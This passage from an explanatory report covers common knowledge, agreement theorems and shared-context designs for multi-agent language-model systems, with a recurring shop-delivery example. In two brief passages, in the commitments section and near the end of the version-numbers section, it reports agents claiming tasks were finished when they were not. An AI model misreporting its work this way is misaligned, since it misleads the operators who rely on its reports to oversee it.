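Since strict common knowledge is unattainable, Halpern and Moses define weaker states that are enough for many purposes. They start from a definition of common knowledge that avoids the endless list. After the father's announcement, the children are in a state where each knows that someone is muddy and that they are all in this state. Relaxing the requirement that they all enter the state at the same moment gives three attainable versions.

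| Version | When each agent comes to know the fact, and that the state holds | What a log would need |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Within a period of length ε | Every agent reads each entry within a fixed period |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time | Every agent reads each entry sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | At time T on its own clock | Every agent reads the entry before a stated time T |

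The agents must also be able to rely on the condition in the last column being met. If an agent may never read an entry, the others cannot assume that it will. Halpern and Moses prove that generals with unreliable messengers cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. The generals can make this highly likely, which is often good enough.

People don't seem to check a long list of who knows what either. Clark and Marshall, in *Reference Diaries*, ask what knowledge two people must share before one can refer to a woman simply as "she". Their later paper, *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, describes two ways a group can come to have common knowledge, as Halpern and Moses summarise it. One is membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, can assume that other drivers know what a red light means. The other is co-presence, which means being together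 when something happens, as the children were when their father spoke. Both give people grounds to assume common knowledge without working through its levels.

A log that agents read at different times doesn't provide co-presence, and a read receipt adds only one level of knowledge, like an acknowledgement in the two generals problem. Community membership is easier to imitate, because operators can give every agent the same rule before it starts work. If the software makes all agents read new entries by nine and they all know this, an entry posted at eight can be timestamped common knowledge at nine.

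Between eight and nine, some agents will have read the entry and others won't. Halpern and Moses describe the same problem in databases spread over several sites, which record a transaction at slightly different times. They call the interval a "window of vulnerability", because the sites' histories can be inconsistent until every site has recorded the transaction. In a log, one agent might act on a new delivery date while another still works from the old one. This wouldn't happen if changes took effect at a stated later time and everyone read them before then. But even with perfect timing, the agents would have common knowledge only of the entry's words, and the shop's agents read "by Friday" differently.

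### Aumann's agreement theorem

Agents with different evidence may also need to agree on how likely something is. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two agents must assign the same probability to an event if they have the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for the event. Having the same prior means that, before either learned anything, both agents assigned the same probability as each other to each possible state. The result holds even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

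The proof uses the list of states from the test for common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that A assigns the event probability p, then that probability is p in every one of A's cells on the list. The list consists of whole cells, so the probability of the event given the entire list is an average of these values, which is also p. If it is also common knowledge that B assigns the event probability q, the same argument shows that the probability given the entire list is q, so p and q are equal.

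Agents can reach the outcome the theorem describes through conversation. Suppose the nine states are equally likely and the true state is 1. A and B know each other's partitions, and they take turns announcing their current probability for the event {3,4}, meaning that the state is either 3 or 4.

| Step | States the speaker thinks possible | Announcement | States consistent with all announcements |
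|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A speaks | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| 2. B speaks | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| 3. A speaks | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4. B speaks | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

A would also have announced 1/3 in the cell {4,5,6}, but 0 in {7,8,9}, so its first announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9. B's reply of 1/2 rules out 5 and 6, where B would now have announced 0. A then repeats 1/3, which gives B new information even though the number hasn't changed. In state 4, A would have used B's reply to work out the exact state and announced 1. B can therefore rule out 4, and its probability falls to 1/3, the same as A's.

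The two now agree that the event is one-third likely, although neither has revealed its evidence directly. They have not found out the truth, which is that the state is 1 and the event did not happen.

### One word for two events

Now suppose A and B refer to the event by a name, such as "delay", but A uses the word for {3,4} and B uses it for {2,3,4}. Both know only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. A says the probability of a delay is 1/3, and B says it is 2/3. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and neither has evidence about the state that the other lacks. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because the probabilities are for different events.

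If A and B don't realise this, talking can make matters worse. Suppose they start again with their original partitions, and each assumes the other means the same thing by "delay" as it does. A announces 1/3. Under B's definition, A would have announced 2/3 in {1,2,3}, 1/3 in {4,5,6} and 0 in {7,8,9}, so B concludes that A's cell is {4,5,6}. B's own cell is {1,2,3,4}, which leaves only state 4, so B announces with certainty that there is a delay. B has reasoned correctly from an honest announcement but is now certain that the state is 4, when it is still 1. A could notice the problem in this case, because under A's definition B should have announced either 1/2 or 0. With other numbers, B's reply might have seemed normal.

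In Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, the common prior is broad enough to cover this difficulty, since it would also assign shared probabilities to every way of understanding an ambiguous sentence. A would then allow from the start that B might mean {2,3,4}, and could treat B's answers as evidence about the word's meaning as well as the state. This saves the theorem, but only by assuming that the agents already agree on how likely each interpretation is.

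### How much communication agreement takes

Aaronson asks whether ideal agents might fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. He considers two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. He proves that 1/(δε²) messages are always enough for their estimates to differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter how much evidence the agents have. If ε and δ are both one quarter, 64 messages suffice, and if both are one tenth, 1,000 suffice.

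The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all states the prior allows. As long as the agents disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². Since estimates never exceed 1, the average can rise this way at most 1/(δε²) times. Aaronson also shows that two-bit messages are enough, though the bound then has a larger constant. Each agent only has to indicate whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the conversation so far.

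N agents who pass messages through a network need at most on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of steps between any two of them. If everyone communicates through a central hub, d is 2, and the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Doing the calculations is a greater obstacle than exchanging the messages. Aaronson gives a method by which agents with limited computing power can send messages nearly indistinguishable from those of ideal agents. The time it takes doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals 262,144 when δ and ε are both one quarter. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

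Agents can also agree while remaining ignorant of the answer. Suppose A has seen one fair coin toss and B another, and the question is whether the results match. Each announces a probability of 1/2, so they agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing, although they have distributed knowledge of the answer. A shared log would settle the question if it recorded their observations, but not if it recorded only their conclusions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition, called rectangle substitutes, under which agents who agree are also accurate. Roughly, the condition is that each agent's information is worth less the more one already knows of the other's. It also ensures that agents who nearly agree stay close to agreement, whereas in general they can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

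Talking until they agree can be an inefficient way for agents to make a decision. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best, after which a third party acts. This exchange can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that need little communication. The value of the resulting decision can also fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

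### Agreement without a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a condition that a computer program can meet. In the main example, a doctor and a predictive model see different information about each patient. They exchange predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other, then learn the outcome and go on to the next patient.

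The condition is called conversation calibration. Among all the cases in which the doctor has just said 40% and the model then predicts 60% in a given round, the outcome must occur 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the doctor's replies. An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but an agent can also meet it without any prior, by correcting its past errors. Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictive model into one that is approximately calibrated in this sense, whoever it is paired with.

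If both parties are calibrated, then over enough cases they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of those cases, which matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations improve them more. When the parties predict d quantities at once, the bound becomes d/(ε²δ).

The parties can also exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, so the doctor only has to name a treatment. They agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, however many quantities the prediction involves. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 for a single numerical prediction, although ε measures a loss in value for actions and a difference between predictions for numbers. In larger groups, calibration is only needed between one central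 party and each of the others, in both directions.

These results are upper bounds on the communication that agents need. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a lower bound, an amount that some problems require whatever method the agents use. For N agents who must agree to within ε on each of M objectives, this bound is on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Two agents can need on the order of log(1/ε) bits to agree on one objective, because t bits can distinguish only 2ᵗ cases. Every pair must agree on every objective, and doubling the number of agents from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Greater precision adds relatively few bits, but the number of objectives can be enormous if the agents have to agree on every distinct task.

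The proof counts each pair of agents separately. Many agents can read the same log entry, so agents with a shared log might write much less than the bound suggests, though each would still have to read what the others wrote. Aaronson's bound for a hub grows more slowly with the number of agents, but it requires a common prior, whereas Nayebi allows each agent its own.

### Assumptions that real agents break

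| Assumption | Results that rely on it | How real agents break it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents estimate the same thing | All of them | They use one word for different events |
| They have a common prior | Aumann, Aaronson | They differ in training or upbringing |
| Each can work out what the other would have announced in other states | The exchange of announcements, Aaronson | They know little about the other's evidence or reasoning |
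| They report their estimates honestly | Aumann, Aaronson | They gain something by misreporting |
| They face many cases and learn the outcomes | Collina and colleagues | The job happens only once, or nobody checks the result |

Aaronson considers the common prior the weakest of Aumann's assumptions, and he gives an example of how far real people are from satisfying it. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they were ideal agents with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that. Two copies of one language model are probably closer to having a common prior than two people are. But this helps only if they treat their separate instructions and records as evidence and draw the right conclusions from them, which identical training doesn't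 guarantee.

The approach of Collina and colleagues requires less of the agents' starting points and also offers some protection against differences in meaning. Both parties check their predictions against the same recorded outcomes, so a party that uses a word in its own sense can detect that it keeps being wrong. Suppose the shop's agents forecast whether each of hundreds of orders will "ship by Friday", and someone then records whether the parcel had arrived by then. A warehouse agent that took the phrase to mean dispatch would find its forecasts too high and would have to lower them, even if nobody explained the word. Someone would still have to choose arrival as the outcome to record, and a single urgent order would be over before the agent had learned anything.

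## How does a shared-context layer work?

The theory of messages and agreement leaves out the software that transmits the messages. In a working system, a fact goes through several steps before another agent can use it. Suppose a shipping carrier moves its Friday collection from four o'clock to two. The warehouse agent reads the new time on the carrier's website. The customer-service agent needs it too, or it may promise a customer that an order placed at three on Friday will leave the same day.

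### From observation to action

The warehouse agent sees the change through a tool call, a request its software sends to the website. The reply becomes part of the agent's context, the text its language model reads before choosing each step. The agent won't see a footnote limiting the new time to one week unless the tool returns it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text then stays in the context unchanged. The agent will keep treating two o'clock as the collection time even after the carrier changes it again.

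Next, the agent decides whether the change is worth recording and, if so, puts it into words. The wording can omit details. For example, "Collection now 2 p.m." leaves out the day and the source. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss is unavoidable, because a model's internal state contains more than a sentence can express and different states can produce the same message. They argue this from theory and do not measure how much the loss matters.

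The layer then stores the entry. A simple layer keeps whatever arrived last, so an agent that saves its own version of the record a moment later can erase the new collection time. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to one record at once under this rule and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

The customer-service agent can use the entry only once it is in that agent's context. Until then, the agent may be working from an old private copy. *Token Coherence* (2026) borrows a solution from computer processors, whose cores also keep private copies of shared data. When a record changes, the layer marks the other copies as invalid, and an agent fetches the new text when it next reads the record.

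The customer-service agent still has to interpret the words. It might take "2 p.m." as the latest time for customers to order, even though an order placed at 1:55 would not be packed in time. The lorry may also be full by the time the agent acts. The layer controls how information is stored and delivered, and it can influence what agents write, for example by requiring a source or a definition, but each agent interprets the information itself.

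### Transcripts and summaries

The most complete record one agent can pass to another is its full transcript, with every instruction, tool result and message so far. Lyu and colleagues describe systems in which each agent inherits the previous agent's context, and others in which the context is cleared and the next agent reads the current state. Both methods keep the next agent up to date, but they let only one agent work at a time.

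Agents that work in parallel and send everything to everyone soon have a lot to read. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) count n(n − 1) messages per round when each of n agents sends its response to all the others, which is 12 messages for four agents and 90 for ten. Each round also lasts until the slowest agent finishes.

Summaries take less processing, and in many systems a main agent collects them and passes on what it thinks the others need. Mao and colleagues give an example of how this can lose important information. The task was to speed up searches in Django, a framework for building websites, by combining several search conditions into one. A helper agent found that this could change the results. For example, a search for customers with an order from May and an order over £100 can return more people than a search for customers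 with a single order that meets both conditions. The main agent received this warning but treated it as a trade-off, not as a reason to rule the idea out. It went back to the unsafe simplification, and the run failed.

### Blackboards

Agents in a blackboard system build up a solution in one shared place instead of sending each other messages. The design comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program from the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, presents it both as a solution to speech recognition and as a general way to coordinate independent processes. Each entry on the blackboard was a hypothesis, such as a guess about which word someone had spoken. According to *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, every hypothesis had the same fixed set of attributes, and the blackboard could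 hold rival partial solutions at the same time.

The programs that used such a board didn't need information about each other, but they did have to use the board's way of representing information. Their designers could arrange this in advance by fixing the attributes. Blackboards for language models mostly hold ordinary text, which each agent has to interpret for itself.

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes one of these newer versions. In each round, a language model acting as the control unit picks the agents to contribute. Each chosen agent reads the whole board and adds a message. One agent looks for contradictions and can send the agents involved to a private space to discuss them. Another deletes useless or repeated messages, which saves tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The agents have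 no memory of their own, so if a useful message is deleted by mistake, they all lose it.

The system averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions, compared with 80.6% for the best of three multi-agent systems with fixed structures and 80.1% for a single model reasoning step by step. On a set of mathematics problems, it used the second-fewest tokens of the multi-agent systems compared. The accuracy gain was small and depended on the model. When all the agents ran on the weaker of the two models, they solved 58.4% of the mathematics problems, while a single agent with that model solved 62.2%.

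Han and Zhang also found that all the agents reached the same answer on 89.8% of general-knowledge questions but only 29.4% of the mathematics problems. Some of the disagreement must come from calculation errors, but sharing the whole board was clearly not enough to bring the agents to the same conclusion.

### Shared long-term memory

A blackboard usually serves one problem, but shared long-term memory keeps entries for later tasks and soon contains more than an agent can read at once. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists selecting relevant context and sharing it between agents as separate operations. A search program typically selects the entries that best match an agent's query.

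Two agents with the same memory can therefore end up with different information. If one searches for "carrier collection" and the other for "delivery promise", the second might miss an entry about two o'clock that the first finds. An agent also won't learn of a later correction until it searches again, unless the software sends updates.

### Hidden states and caches

Some newer systems pass a model's internal numbers between agents instead of text. In each of its layers, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. It also stores numbers called keys and values for the tokens it has already processed, in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. When agents communicate in text, the receiver has to process the words from the beginning, and the sender's internal representations go unused, as *KVMARK* (2026) explains. With the sender's cache,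 the receiver can continue as if it had read the sender's context itself, according to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026).

In early experiments, *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) found that sending compressed caches between models with different contexts was 8.5 times faster than sending text. Full caches are large, so some methods use only part of them. One method that *KVMARK* describes keeps only 10–20% of the token positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the numbers from a single layer.

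The simplest methods also require both agents to use the same kind of model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) removes this requirement by training a converter between different models. When the receiving agent had not seen the material, this method did better than communicating in text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and Qwen3 model pair.

A cache avoids the losses of putting a state into words, but it doesn't make the two agents alike. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), the receiver combines the cache with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role. A warehouse agent and a customer-service agent could therefore continue from the same cache and still take "ship" differently. The cache might also pass on the sender's misreading, and a person couldn't find the mistake just by reading the cache. Zhou and colleagues doubt that language suits communication between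 agents, but they acknowledge that language makes human oversight easier.

| Design | Who writes | Who decides what is read | When updates arrive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The software records the agent's work | Nobody, since the next agent gets everything | At handover | Reading it all |
| Summaries | Each agent, then often a main agent | The main agent | When the main agent passes them on | Waiting, but few tokens |
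| Blackboard | The agents that the control unit picks | The designer, who may have agents read the whole board | When an agent's next turn comes | The board's text in every prompt |
| Long-term memory | Any agent with permission | A search program, using the agent's query | At the next search | Searching, plus the entries returned |
| States or caches | The sender's model | The designer of the method | At handover | Moving large amounts of data |

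### A shared record without a main agent

Mao and colleagues designed DeLM (Decentralized Language Models) to reduce the time agents spend waiting for each other or repeating each other's work. In one task, the main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, spent 73% of its time waiting for helpers. DeLM has no main agent. Each agent works in its own copy of the files and submits its own complete solution. The agents coordinate through a task queue and a shared log.

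The queue lists pieces of work and marks each one as open, claimed or done. The first agent reserves a part for itself and posts other parts for its peers. After that, any agent can add work or claim an open item, and each item goes to the first agent to claim it. An agent can hold only one unfinished claim at a time. The queue also shows which agents are still running. If an agent stops before finishing its item, another agent that needs the result can build it in its own copy.

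The log contains what the agents have found out. A FACT entry records a finding supported by observations, and a FAIL entry records an approach or assumption that proved wrong. Both include their scope and evidence so that other agents can judge whether they apply. Agents can attach files for others to inspect or copy, and the software will not overwrite local changes that it cannot account for. By default, an agent reading the log sees only what is new since its last visit. Agents are instructed to read it when they start, before each new subproblem, before combining their work and before submitting.

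Agents can add entries but never edit them. An agent that finds a mistake adds a FAIL entry describing when it occurs, and the correction follows as another entry. Before submitting, each agent is supposed to resolve every reported failure that affects its own solution.

In one debugging task, an agent reported that changing the code for printing expressions had no effect on the faulty output. Another agent read this, looked elsewhere, and found a separate function that bypassed the printing code. In a task to design an optical device, an agent noticed that another agent had just claimed the same five settings to adjust, so it stopped its own search.

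An agent had to notice that overlap because the queue's software detects duplicates only by comparing titles, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces. It would treat "Adjust port widths" and "Tune the openings" as different work even if both agents meant the same thing.

The main tests used ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a live command-line environment) and DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering). Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with a single agent in Codex (OpenAI's coding program) or Claude Code, the same programs using helper agents, and AOrchestra, in which a main agent creates helpers as needed. They ran every system three times. The single-agent and helper rows below show results from Codex for GPT-6 Astra and from Claude Code for Claude Opus 5.5.

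| System | Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.7%, 27 min | 81.7%, 131 min | 88.3%, 17 min | 71.7%, 50 min |
| With helpers | 71.7%, 20 min | 80.0%, 139 min | 90.0%, 16 min | 50.0%, 57 min |
| AOrchestra | 70.0%, 26 min | 76.7%, 157 min | 83.3%, 18 min | 73.3%, 47 min |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0%, 17 min | 93.3%, 65 min | 98.3%, 13 min | 88.3%, 33 min |
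| DeLM, four agents | 81.7%, 13 min | 89.2%, 53 min | 90.0%, 12 min | 90.8%, 32 min |

Two DeLM agents were faster and more accurate than a single agent in all four comparisons. Their total cost per task ranged from 12% less than a single agent's to 79% more. The paper also reports the cost per submission, which is lower because every agent submits a solution, but someone who needs only one solution still pays the total. Reading the log accounted for at most 3.7% of the cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and up to 17.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

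The test used only ten tasks, and results varied between runs. The 85.0% score has a standard deviation of 13 points, about as large as its lead over Codex. Mao and colleagues also chose tasks that had taken Codex a long time, which suits a system meant for long jobs but may exaggerate DeLM's speed advantage. DeLM also did better on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, four DeLM agents running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash solved 66.1%, while AOrchestra solved 55.3%. On two ProgramBench tasks that involved rebuilding a program from scratch in two hours, four agents passed 53% and 50% of the tests, compared with 34% and 30% for Claude Code alone.

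To find out which parts of DeLM mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from the two-agent version on Terminal-Bench. With GPT-6 Astra, the full system was 1.54 times as fast as a single agent, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it was 2.02 times as fast.

| Change to DeLM | Speed relative to one agent, GPT-6 Astra | Speed relative to one agent, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot see what their peers are doing | 0.87× | 0.82× |
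| Agents share results only after finishing an item | 0.98× | 0.93× |
| Direct messages replace the shared log | 1.09× | 1.03× |

Each change removed nearly all of the speed advantage. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, no more than the variation between runs, so DeLM kept most of its accuracy lead even without the log. Perhaps the remaining parts could compensate for the missing one. The log's clearest measured benefit is therefore speed. The experiment doesn't test whether agents interpreted the log's entries in the same way.

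Plain text also worked poorly for exact counting. On OOLONG, a benchmark where agents classify and count many entries, DeLM scored 53.3%, a method that processes the data with code scored 56.0%, and a combination of the two scored 64.0%.

### Version numbers

DeLM protects its log from overwriting because agents can only add to it. A layer that keeps one current text for each record can use version numbers instead. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) traces this method to databases, where it belongs to a family of techniques called optimistic concurrency control. The basic procedure is short:

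1. To read a record, an agent asks for it and receives the text and its version number, v.
2. To write, the agent sends the new text together with v.
3. If v is still the current number, the layer saves the text as version v + 1. It checks and saves in one indivisible step, so no other write can come between them.
4. If the number has changed, the layer saves nothing and returns the current text and number. The agent reads them, reconsiders its change and tries again.

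Here is how this works when the shop's two agents have both read version 7 of an order:

| Step | What happens | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agents read version 7 | 7: "Ship by Friday." |
| 2 | Customer service adds a sentence and sends version number 7; the layer accepts it | 8: "Ship by Friday. Customer leaves on Saturday." |
| 3 | The warehouse tries to add "On schedule" and also sends 7; the layer refuses and returns version 8 | 8: unchanged |
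| 4 | The warehouse reads version 8, adds its words and sends 8; the layer accepts them | 9: "Ship by Friday. Customer leaves on Saturday. On schedule." |

The check stopped the warehouse agent from erasing the sentence about Saturday, because the layer accepts a write only from an agent that has received the latest text. But the warehouse agent still takes "ship" to mean dispatch, so its "on schedule" means that the parcel will leave on Friday. The customer-service agent reads version 9 and concludes that the parcel will arrive on Friday. Both agents have the current text, yet the parcel will arrive after the customer has left. The check could not prevent this because it compared version numbers, 7 with 8, and that cannot detect a difference in meaning.

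Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply a stricter check to teams of coding agents. Their system, STORM, rejects a write if any file the agent has read has since changed, even if the agent is writing to a different file. On 16 programming libraries that agents had to complete, STORM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents working in separate copies and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, STORM again did better than separate copies but slightly worse than a single agent on this measure. The researchers acknowledge that version tracking misses conflicts of meaning, so they have agents leave comments explaining the purpose of each change.

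If the layer checks versions only when an agent writes to the shared record, an agent that only reads can act on outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) describes an agent that sorted support tickets and passed its decisions to other agents. In 3% of sessions, it passed on a decision based on the first version of a ticket even though another agent had rewritten the ticket. The layer didn't check the version it had read because the sorting agent never wrote to the record.

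*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes Concord, a system that addresses outdated context by tracking where each piece of text in an agent's context came from. In the paper's example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still tells a customer that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. When a source changes, Concord either updates the agent's copy or hides it and makes the agent read the source again. The researchers tested this on 40 questions by changing files just after agents had read them. Without help, three models answered 20, 15 and 24 questions correctly. With a notice that a file had changed, they answered 26, 23 and 31 correctly, and with Concord all three answered all 40 correctly.

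Strict checks can also be wasteful, because many changes don't affect what an agent is doing. In ten workloads where agents were likely to conflict, Lyu and colleagues found that making an agent start over after each conflict used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, and took longer. Their own system notifies an agent of the change and lets it decide which of its actions to redo. This system was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another and used only 15% more tokens, but it relies on the agent's interpretation of the change. In 5% of trials with a cheap model, agents misjudged whether a change mattered.

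Agents can make the same kind of misjudgement even when their information is current. In another run that Lyu and colleagues describe, one agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software. A second agent made a trial copy of one of those services before the first agent repaired it, so the copy contained the fault. The first agent's final check listed the copy, but the agent decided the copy was outside the task and reported success.

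## Can shared definitions and checked agreements settle what words mean?

Even when a layer keeps every agent's copy up to date, each agent still has to decide what the words mean. One remedy is to write the meanings down where all the agents can find them. Designers of software agents tried this decades ago, starting with definitions of the messages.

### Languages with declared meanings

Two agent languages, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) from the early 1990s and a later one from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, separate the content of a message from what the sender is doing with it. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) illustrate this with the sentence "the door is open". An agent can inform another that the door is open, request that it be open, or promise that it will be. The shop's entry "Ship the order by Friday" has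 no label to show whether it is an instruction or a promise.

In the foundation's standard, FIPA (2002) defines each type of message by the beliefs and intentions behind it. An agent i may inform an agent j of a proposition φ under this condition:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that i believes φ. The second means that i doesn't think j already has a view on φ, either a firm belief or a leaning one way or the other. The intended result is that j comes to believe φ. Under the standard, this isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how much j trusts i. The standard defines several other types, including "agree", in terms of this one. In one example, an agent asks another to deliver a box to a location, and the second agrees but adds that the job has low priority. By definition, "agree" informs the first agent that the second intends to make the delivery.

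The words inside a message need definitions too, and these come from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. A FIPA message can name the ontology it uses, such as "fruit-market" for an offer to sell plums. The shop's ontology might distinguish a dispatch, when the carrier takes the parcel, from a delivery, when the customer gets it. An agent that doesn't recognise the ontology can answer "not-understood", the only message type every compliant agent must support. This reply helps when an agent detects that it is missing something. The warehouse agent would never send it about "ship", because it already has a meaning for the word.

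Two companies may each have their own ontology. Ontology matching means finding which terms in one correspond to which terms in the other, and programs can do it by comparing the terms' names, their definitions or the data filed under them. Suppose the shop uses "ship date" for the day a parcel arrives, and the carrier uses it for the day of collection. A program that compares names would pair the two terms. One that compares the dates recorded for the same parcels would find that the carrier's are usually two days earlier. But if every parcel so far had been delivered on the day it was collected, the dates would match and the program would miss the difference.

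### Beliefs and public commitments

Definitions based on beliefs are hard to enforce. According to Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), the sender of a request must believe that the hearer can do the task, that the hearer believes this too, and that the sender itself wants the task done, but an observer sees only the message. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects that such definitions don't suit most multi-agent systems, because the agents are independent and differently built, and there is no uniform way to determine what they believe or intend.

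The objection also applies to current agents. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied reported tasks as finished when the state of the system showed they were not. Under a belief-based definition, whether such a report broke the rules depends on whether the agent believed it. An operator could ask the agent, but nobody could check whether that answer was sincere either.

Singh's alternative is to define messages by the public commitments they create. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a version in which a seller who makes an offer takes on a commitment. When the buyer accepts, the buyer owes the price and the seller has to supply the goods, whatever either of them privately believed. Likewise, a call of "foul" changes the state of a football match only if it comes from the referee and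 not a player. If reporting a task as finished commits an agent to that being true, anyone with access to the system can check whether it is.

Commitments specify who owes what to whom, but not what their words mean. Chopra and colleagues point out that a "quote" can mean either the last trading price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell. If a seller means the price and a buyer hears an offer, they will disagree about whether the seller owes anything. A public rule can settle the dispute, for instance by making every quote on the exchange an offer. The seller is then bound even if it meant the price. But the two may still have understood the word differently, and the seller may find out only when the buyer demands the goods.

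A program can check some features of an agreement before anyone writes the agents that will follow it. Chopra and colleagues describe a purchase with three messages. The buyer's Request creates an order number and names an item. The seller's Shipment requires both and fills in a field called "status", and the buyer's Payment requires both and fills in a field called "paid". The buyer can pay before or after the seller sends the goods. The program confirms that every possible sequence of messages can reach completion and that no sequence gives one field two values. In a faulty version, Shipment fills in "paid" instead of "status". The program finds that the buyer and seller could both fill in "paid" at once, and that the purchase can't be completed because no message fills in "status".

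The program would give the same results if the fields had nonsense names. This makes it reliable, but it also means the purchase passes whether the seller sends Shipment when the parcel leaves or when it arrives.

### Company-wide definitions

Agent languages used the same small set of official meanings for every application. Chopra and Singh observed that these meanings were rarely adequate, so developers added others on top without documenting them. Company vocabulary can cause a similar problem. Databricks' *How can multiple AI agents share the same business context?* gives the example of "net sales", which can mean different things to different agents if each builds its own context. Suppose a company sells goods for £100,000, refunds £8,000 and gives £5,000 in discounts. Its net sales are £92,000 if only refunds are deducted and £87,000 if discounts are deducted too.

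Databricks, which sells data software, offers a shared layer of definitions as the solution. Staff can write a glossary, mark sources as trusted or outdated, and store the calculation of "net sales" as reusable database code. The stored calculation is the strongest of these measures, because every agent that uses it gets the same figure without having to interpret a definition. An agent still has to judge whether net sales is the right figure for a manager who asks how last month went.

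The software also infers definitions from a company's existing reports and queries. When two conflict, it ranks them by how much people use them, who wrote them and how recent they are, then gives every agent the top-ranked one. This could make all the agents agree on the wrong definition for a particular job. If the sales team's version appears in hundreds of reports and the accountants' version in three, the accountants' agent might be given the sales team's figure. Because the software draws only on material the current user is allowed to see, agents working for different users could conceivably get different context for the same term. Databricks claims that every agent will resolve a term the same way, but it supports the claim with a description of the product and no measurements.

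### A definition for Friday

The shop could add a record like this one to its log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | "Ship by" a date |
| Meaning | The carrier marks the parcel as delivered no later than 23:59 on that date |
| Owed by | The shop |
| Owed to | The customer |
| Evidence | The carrier's tracking page |

This settles the original dispute. The warehouse agent reads the record, allows two working days for transit and dispatches on Wednesday, and the customer-service agent can predict this. If the parcel is late, the tracking page shows that the shop broke its commitment, so nobody has to work out what the warehouse agent believed.

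Suppose the driver arrives at noon on Friday and finds nobody at home. He leaves the parcel with a neighbour and marks it as delivered. The neighbour goes away for the weekend, and the customer leaves for her trip on Saturday without the parcel. The shop has met the definition, though the customer would say it missed the deadline.

The shop could tighten the definition so that only delivery to the customer's own household counts. But then a parcel would count as late if the customer had asked the driver to leave it next door. The shop could add an exception for parcels redirected at the customer's request, but it would then have to decide what to do when someone redirects a parcel by mistake. To decide these cases sensibly, the shop needs to know why the customer wanted the item by Friday. Recording the reason ("needed for a trip on Saturday") would help, but the agents would have to interpret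 that too.

### How much detail is enough

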